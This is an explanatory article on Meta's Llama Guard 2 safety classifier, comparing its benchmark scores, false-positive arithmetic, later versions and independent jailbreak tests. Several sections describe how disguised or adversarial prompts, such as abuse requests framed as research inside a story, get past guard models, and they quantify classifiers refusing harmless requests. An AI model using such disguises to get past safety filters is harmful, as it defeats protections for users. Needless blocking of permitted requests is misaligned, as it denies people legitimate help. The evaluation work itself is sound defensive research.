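XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The scores imply that Llama Guard 2 caught 175 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 21 of the safe ones, while GPT-4 caught 188 and wrongly flagged 32. GPT-4 therefore caught 13 more unsafe prompts but raised 11 more false alarms, a trade-off many developers would accept.

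A better test would be to lower Llama Guard 2's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as GPT-4, then compare how much unsafe content each caught. The Llama Team had the scores to do this but reported only the results at a threshold of 0.5.

The first Llama Guard's entries for XSTest and the OpenAI data are identical, which looks like a copying error. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so any false positive rate on it must be a multiple of 0.004. The other four XSTest rates fit, but 0.079 does not. The duplicated figures therefore probably belong to the OpenAI column, and the first Llama Guard's real XSTest result is missing. This makes the row unreliable for measuring how much version 2 improved on XSTest. Meta could have made the error, or somebody could have introduced it when copying the card. The table's caption also wrongly describes these public datasets as Meta's internal test set.

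### The BeaverTails overlap and the fine-tuning result

The BeaverTails result needs more care because the Llama Team found that their training data overlapped with the dataset's standard test split. Both datasets draw on the same collection of Anthropic prompts but may divide it differently, so a prompt in the BeaverTails test split could have been in Meta's training set.

To avoid testing Llama Guard 2 on prompts it was trained on, the Llama Team made their own split of BeaverTails-30k, following Anthropic's original division into training and test prompts, which they had also used for their own data. This was the right fix, but Meta's 0.736 is therefore not directly comparable with scores on the standard split. Outsiders who use the standard split risk testing the model on prompts it has already seen, which could make it look better than it is.

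BeaverTails has a lower bar for calling something unsafe than Meta's policy does. MDJudge did better on it partly because its developers had trained it on BeaverTails data. The Llama Team then gave Llama Guard 2 the same advantage:

| Model | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.736 | 0.059 |
| Llama Guard 2, fine-tuned on BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.101 |
| MDJudge | 0.849 | 0.098 |

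After fine-tuning, the two models perform almost equally well, so most of the original gap probably came from the difference in policy. If about 55% of Meta's split is unsafe, as in the version of BeaverTails that Liu and colleagues used, recall rose from roughly 61% to 80%. False alarms also rose, by 42 per 1,000 safe replies.

Training on a stricter policy could easily make the fine-tuned model flag more content that Meta's own policy allows, but the Llama Team do not report its score on their internal test in the model card. Developers who fine-tune the classifier should run it on their old test data as well as the new.

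### How often a flag is right

A false positive rate of 4% sounds low, but in most applications nearly all messages are safe. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. Assume a recall of 90%. Meta does not report this figure, but it is in the range that the main table implies. With the reported false positive rate of 4%:

- Llama Guard 2 correctly flags 90 of the 100 unsafe messages.
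- It wrongly flags 396 of the 9,900 safe messages.
- Of the 486 flags, 90 are right, or about 19%.

The assumed recall hardly affects the result. Even if the classifier caught all 100 unsafe messages, only 20% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate matters much more. Lowering it to 2% would raise the share of correct flags to 31%.

Ordinary users may trigger fewer false alarms than Meta's test does, because the test builds on Anthropic's conversations about harmful requests, and everyday requests, such as one for a soup recipe, are easier to classify as safe. The difference may be modest, though, since Liu and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3.1% on ToxicChat's real user messages.

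Whether 19% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged messages. If a person reviews each one, the classifier is very useful because it cuts the number of messages to read from 10,000 to 486. If the application refuses every flagged message, it blocks 396 harmless requests to stop 90 harmful ones.

The same arithmetic changes the comparison with GPT-4, whose extra catches and extra false alarms on XSTest, relative to Llama Guard 2, were nearly equal in number. At the same error rates, but with 100 unsafe messages in 10,000, GPT-4 would catch six or seven more unsafe messages and wrongly flag about 436 more safe ones. That ratio, about 67 extra false alarms for each extra catch, makes Meta's preference for the lower false positive rate look sensible. The ratio in real use would probably be lower, because XSTest's harmless prompts are unusually tricky.

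### Llama Guard 3

On 23 July 2024, three months after releasing Llama Guard 2, Meta announced its replacement, Llama Guard 3, in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly*. The new version is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, about the same size as Llama Guard 2. It handles longer conversations and supports eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. It adds the two MLCommons categories that Llama Guard 2 lacked, defamation and elections, and a fourteenth category for attempts to abuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run programs.

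Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the card for the new version, has the only direct comparison between the two:

| Test | Llama Guard 2: F1 / false positive rate | Llama Guard 3: F1 / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English responses | 0.877 / 0.081 | 0.939 / 0.040 |
| French | 0.911 / 0.012 | 0.943 / 0.036 |
| German | 0.795 / 0.062 | 0.877 / 0.032 |
| Hindi | 0.832 / 0.062 | 0.871 / 0.050 |
| Italian | 0.681 / 0.039 | 0.873 / 0.038 |
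| Portuguese | 0.845 / 0.032 | 0.860 / 0.060 |
| Spanish | 0.876 / 0.001 | 0.875 / 0.023 |
| Thai | 0.822 / 0.078 | 0.834 / 0.030 |
| Search tool calls | 0.749 / 0.284 | 0.856 / 0.174 |
| Code interpreter abuse | 0.683 / 0.670 | 0.885 / 0.125 |

Llama Guard 3 clearly outperforms Llama Guard 2 in English. Its recall was 0.931, while Llama Guard 2's works out at about 0.86. On XSTest, Meta reports the same F1 for both versions but fewer false positives for Llama Guard 3.

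The two models' scores in the other languages are closer than one might expect, given that Meta advertised multilingual support only for Llama Guard 3. In Spanish, Llama Guard 2 does slightly better, with the same F1 score and almost no false positives. Llama Guard 3 also produces more false positives in French and Portuguese, despite Meta's general statement that its false positive rates are much lower. For code interpreter abuse, Llama Guard 2 flags two thirds of the safe examples, which makes it unsuitable for that task.

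This time Llama Guard 2 is the older model, and the test is built around its successor's categories. Its F1 in English fell from 0.915 on Meta's earlier test to 0.877 on this one, and its false positive rate doubled from 0.040 to 0.081. New categories can explain extra misses but don't readily explain extra false alarms, so the newer test probably contains harder safe examples. At a false positive rate of 8.1%, only about 10% of the flags would be correct for the chatbot with 10,000 messages.

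With Llama 3.2, Meta expanded this generation to include a 1B model for phones and similar devices and an 11B model that also accepts images.

### Llama Guard 4 and what Meta offers now

Meta announced Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025 in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy and security* (2025). It has 12 billion parameters and judges text and images together, including several images in one prompt. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a larger chat model, and training the smaller model as a classifier. It uses the same 14 categories as Llama Guard 3.

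Meta compared Llama Guard 4 only with Llama Guard 3. The model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, lists a recall of 69% on English responses (4 percentage points higher than Llama Guard 3), a false positive rate of 11% (3 points lower) and an F1 of 61% (8 points higher). In the other seven languages, recall was 43%, 2 points lower than Llama Guard 3's.

Llama Guard 3 must therefore have scored an F1 of about 53% on the new English test, after scoring 94% on Meta's previous one. The new figures give every category equal weight, so rare and difficult categories count for more, and the test items may also be harder. Llama Guard 2's 0.915 and Llama Guard 4's 0.61 come from different tests, so they don't show that the older model is better.

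As of December 2026, Llama Guard 4 appears to be the newest version. Meta calls it the latest safeguard model and recommends it as a direct replacement for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3, but keeps the 1B version for small devices. In August 2026, the model menu on Meta's developer site, as shown on the page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, listed Llama Guard 4 but no earlier version. Meta therefore no longer promotes Llama Guard 2, though it still had a documentation page for the model in April 2026.

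The future of the Llama Guard series is uncertain. Meta's model card for Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF, an open-weight model from August 2026, recommends additional guardrails but does not name Llama Guard. In March 2026, Groq, which hosts models for developers, replaced Llama Guard 4 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which works from a policy that the developer writes.

Anyone upgrading from Llama Guard 2 should check the category codes before switching, because Meta renumbered them. In Llama Guard 2, S10 means Suicide & Self-Harm. In versions 3 and 4, S10 means Hate, and self-harm is S11, which used to mean Sexual Content. An application that sends every S10 to a crisis team would keep running after the upgrade but would send the team hate speech instead of self-harm content.

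## How it performed in independent tests, including jailbreaks

Two months after Meta released Llama Guard 2, *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested it alongside nine other open moderation models and GPT-4. Most of the researchers work at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab. The paper also introduced a competing guard model, WildGuard, so its comparisons need to be read with some care.

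### Public datasets

The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | First Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | | |
| ToxicChat | 61.6 | 47.1 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.8 | 76.1 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| Aegis | 74.1 | 71.8 | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.0 | 95.8 | 100 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 67.2 | 94.0 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Average | 74.4 | 77.0 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
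| **Responses** | | | | |
| HarmBench | 52.0 | 77.8 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 48.4 | 51.6 | 67.9 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | 67.1 | 71.8 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| XSTest | 82.0 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| Average | 62.4 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 |

Llama Guard 2 classifies responses better than the first Llama Guard on all four datasets. Its BeaverTails and SafeRLHF scores may be slightly inflated, because both datasets use prompts that overlap with Meta's training data.

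Llama Guard 2's improvement on prompts comes entirely from HarmBench. Without that dataset, it averages 72.7, compared with 76.1 for the first Llama Guard. Part of the HarmBench gain is probably due to the intellectual property category Meta added in version 2, since HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text.

ToxicChat is the only one of the five prompt sets made up of real users' messages to a chatbot, and Llama Guard 2 did much worse on it than its predecessor. The result looks solid, because the error rates in Liu and colleagues' separate test give the same F1 of 47. ToxicChat's definition of toxicity differs from the policies of both Llama Guard versions, so that mismatch alone probably doesn't explain the drop. For anyone whose traffic resembles ToxicChat, it is worth comparing the two versions before upgrading.

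### Direct and adversarial prompts

These public datasets contain few jailbreaks, so Rao and colleagues built their own test. They generated harmful and harmless direct prompts, then had a language model rewrite them using two to seven tricks collected from real conversations. In one example from their instructions to annotators, a user asks for more abusive emails, says they are for research on hate speech, and wants them placed in the middle of a story. The correct label is harmful because the user is still asking for abuse. In another example, a user asks in coded language about the science behind explosives, which should be labeled harmless.

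Three annotators labelled each item, and the majority vote set its label. The table gives F1 for each half of the test. Nvidia made Aegis-Guard by fine-tuning the first Llama Guard, and the table shows results for its stricter version. MD-Judge, the guard model from Meta's own comparison, checks only responses.

| System | Direct prompts | Adversarial prompts | Responses to direct prompts | Responses to adversarial prompts |
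|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama Guard | 70.5 | 32.6 | 66.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 78.2 | 47.9 |
| Aegis-Guard | 82.0 | 74.5 | 57.6 | 40.4 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 85.0 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 73.6 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 68.4 |

The adversarial half has 341 harmful and 455 harmless prompts. If Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged no more than 10% of the harmless ones, its F1 of 46.1 means it missed about two thirds of the harmful ones (a recall between 0.30 and 0.34). On direct prompts, the same assumption gives a recall between 0.75 and 0.84.

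WildGuard's scores are the least trustworthy in the table, because Rao and colleagues trained it on data from the pipeline that produced the test. When they left the adversarial examples out of its training, its score on adversarial prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. GPT-4's scores may also be inflated, because they ran it on the finished test and re-examined the labels it disagreed with. Any changes would have brought the labels closer to GPT-4's answers.

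The test also counts as harmful some content that Meta's policy doesn't cover, such as misinformation. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may lower other models' scores. Their annotators didn't always agree with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses.

These objections weaken the ranking, but they don't explain why Llama Guard 2 scored 39.5 points lower on adversarial prompts than on direct ones. The policy and annotation process were the same for both halves, and the share of harmful prompts was similar, at 43% and 46%. If less reliable labels for disguised requests had caused the drop, the other models should have dropped just as far, but GPT-4 fell by 11.8 points and Aegis-Guard, which Rao and colleagues had no part in training, by only 7.5.

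The first Llama Guard lost 37.9 points. Meta's upgrade therefore improved scores on both kinds of prompt by similar amounts and left the weakness to jailbreaks unchanged.

Llama Guard 2 may have missed these disguised prompts because Meta's training data contained too few of them. The base model, Llama 3 8B, is probably not the cause, since it scored 84.2 on adversarial prompts when Rao and colleagues trained it on WildGuard's data. Like WildGuard's own score, this one benefits from training and test data that come from the same source, but it shows that a model of this size can learn to recognise these disguises.

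Rao and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell a refusal from an answer. Llama Guard 2 scored 53.8 against WildGuard's 88.6, but Meta never trained it for this task. The researchers counted every "safe" verdict as a refusal, so calling a helpful answer to a harmless question "safe" counted as an error. The low score is a good reason not to use Llama Guard 2 to measure how often a chatbot refuses, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the classifier.

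### What happened when it guarded a chatbot

A jailbreak that the guard model misses does no harm if the chatbot refuses it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, therefore counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the guard model and the chatbot's own safety training. Rao and colleagues measured roughly this in a filtering trial.

The researchers sent 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless adversarial prompts to Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Llama Guard 2 checked both the prompt and the response, and a refusal replaced the chatbot's answer if it flagged either as harmful. They repeated the trial with Llama 3 8B Instruct and with a version of Tulu 2 trained further to resist jailbreaks. Each cell gives the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that still got a compliant answer), followed by the share of harmless prompts refused.

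| Filter | Tulu 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Tulu 2 with extra safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% / 0.0% | 17.4% / 7.6% | 2.3% / 1.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% / 0.8% | 14.2% / 8.4% | 1.9% / 1.6% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% / 4.4% | 10.1% / 10.8% | 1.9% / 10.1% |
| Aegis-Guard | 12.4% / 16.0% | 6.0% / 20.8% | 0.9% / 16.8% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% / 0.4% | 1.1% / 8.0% | 0.7% / 1.7% |

With Tulu 2, Llama Guard 2 stopped about 534 of the 1,596 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or one in three. With Llama 3, it stopped 64 of 348, or fewer than one in five. The jailbreaks that get past a better-trained chatbot also seem to be harder for the filter to catch, so you can't multiply the chatbot's failure rate by the filter's as if they were independent.

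Llama Guard 2 added only two refusals among the 250 harmless prompts, and WildGuard added one. Aegis-Guard stopped far more attacks but refused 40 of the harmless prompts. Some of its advantage therefore comes from flagging prompts more readily, and a lower threshold might have made Llama Guard 2 do the same.

WildGuard's 2.4% again comes from prompts made with the same method as its training data. The attack success rate also overstates the actual harm, because GPT-4 judged only whether the chatbot complied, so a useless reply to a harmful request could still count as a successful attack. Even so, half as many attacks succeeded with MD-Judge, which was not trained on WildGuard's data, as with Llama Guard 2.

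Extra safety training for the chatbot reduced the attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.3% without any filter, although this training also used data from the same family as the test. A developer who can retrain the chatbot will probably gain more from doing so than from adding Llama Guard 2.

### Judging replies to jailbreaks

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports a much better result for Llama Guard 2 on responses. To choose an automatic judge of whether a jailbreak had worked, the researchers compared six candidates on 300 prompt-response pairs, 200 from jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Three experts labelled the jailbreak pairs and agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

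| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| First Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Matching set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 110 harmful replies, of which Llama Guard 2 caught 98 and the first Llama Guard caught 43. This is the clearest evidence that version 2 improved at detecting jailbroken responses, and the researchers had no guard model of their own in the comparison.

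The error rates in the table give an F1 of about 84, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.9 that Rao and colleagues found for responses to adversarial prompts. Some of the difference comes from the mix of items, since harmful replies make up 37% of Chao and colleagues' set but only 17% of Rao and colleagues' full response set. At 17%, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 70, still about 22 points higher than Rao and colleagues' result.

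The rest of the difference may come from how clear the cases were. Chao and colleagues' experts rarely disagreed, while Rao and colleagues' annotators often did. Chao and colleagues also wrote custom instructions for the Llama Guard models, and they define a judge's task as comparing the reply with the attacker's real goal. That comparison is easier when the classifier is given the goal openly than when it is given only the disguised prompt. A live filter isn't given the user's real goal, so Rao and colleagues' lower figure is probably the safer guide for that use.

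Llama Guard 2 is a reasonable lightweight judge for grading jailbreak experiments, though its false positives would inflate attack success rates. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as the judge for their benchmark instead. A later survey, *SoK* (2026), found moderate agreement between "LlamaGuard" and human judges, with attack success rates differing by 8.33 percentage points. The survey gives no version number beside that result, so the figure can't be attributed to Llama Guard 2.

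### Meta's remedy and the evidence for it

In the Llama Guard 2 model card, reproduced in *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, Meta warns that adversarial attacks or prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text the model reads) could bypass the classifier or change what it does. Meta adds that Llama Guard can detect harmful content reliably with the help of external components, citing *RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024).

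Yuan and colleagues' paper appeared before Llama Guard 2 and tested the first Llama Guard. They used 100 harmful requests, both as written and with added text designed to defeat safety measures. Llama Guard caught 84% of the plain requests and between 65% and 79% of the altered ones, depending on the attack. Their full system, RigorLLM, caught 99% to 100%.

The most important added component was a nearest-neighbour classifier (KNN). It turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar labelled examples, and uses their labels. An attack that changes the model's classification may barely change the prompt's meaning, so the altered prompt is still close to other harmful ones.

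Yuan and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Detection fell to between 72% and 81% without the KNN, but didn't change without Llama Guard's verdict. Llama Guard was still useful, however, because the KNN used numerical representations from inside the model.

This is weak evidence for Meta's claim about Llama Guard 2. The jailbreak test included no harmless prompts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The attacks also came from work on other models, and Yuan and colleagues say that stronger attacks adapted to RigorLLM might succeed.

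The card also suggests a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Chao and colleagues tested one with the chatbot Vicuna. For an attack that adds near-gibberish to prompts, the filter cut the success rate from 80% to 3%, but it barely affected the other three attacks, which still succeeded 69% to 90% of the time. Rao and colleagues' adversarial prompts are mostly ordinary prose, so this filter would probably block few of them.

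Meta later released a separate small classifier, now called Llama Prompt Guard 2, to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection. It comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks. A separate classifier makes sense because a prompt that tells a chatbot to ignore its rules may contain nothing that belongs in Llama Guard 2's 11 categories, so a content classifier could correctly label it safe.

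### Retraining on new jailbreaks

Another option is to retrain Llama Guard 2 whenever someone finds a new jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the classifier filtering prompts for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Peng and colleagues started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to generate up to 1,000 imitations of each, with different harmful requests. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these and an equal number of harmless prompts, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

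The retrained filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for variants it had not been trained on. Adding the full set of imitations to the original training examples lowered the average success rate across both groups of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%.

Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues point out that this result is somewhat optimistic because the harmless training and test prompts both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

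Together with the Llama 3 8B result from Rao and colleagues, this suggests that the weakness comes largely from training and that developers can fix it for known attacks. But the fix depends on noticing the first successful jailbreak, which Peng and colleagues assume developers can do. They also say that rapid retraining may not be enough where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. Their variants belonged to the same six families of attack, so the experiment doesn't show how the retrained model would handle a new family.

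None of the trials described so far tested Llama Guard 2 against persistent attackers who tailor their prompts to it. Other research on attacking guard models shows that such attackers can get past them, so the attack success rates above are better read as a minimum.

### Tests of newer guard models

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts but did not include Llama Guard 2. The Llama Guard models in the test were the 8B and 1B versions of Llama Guard 3 and a 7B model that Young describes as a community fine-tune.

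| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but did far worse on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. Young suspects that developers tuned their models to public benchmarks, or even trained on them, but says the test can't prove it.

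Llama Guard 3 8B's score also fell by half, mostly because the mix of prompts changed. The public set seems to include 500 harmless chats, which the model nearly always marked as safe, while almost all the new prompts are harmful. Counting only harmful prompts, it caught roughly 22% of the public ones and 19% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard actually got worse, falling from about 91% to 30% and from about 84% to 38%, respectively. WildGuard's near-perfect filtering of Tulu 2 would therefore probably not carry over to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

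Young's new prompts are a harsh and sometimes debatable test. In one prompt, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. That could be the start of a scam or an ordinary question, and a model following Meta's policy could reasonably call it safe. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

The comparison still matters for anyone considering replacing Llama Guard 2 with Llama Guard 3 8B to stop jailbreaks. The newer model scored better on Meta's tests of ordinary content, but in Young's test it let through nearly four in five harmful prompts. The 1B version caught more of them, but it also flagged over a third of the harmless prompts.
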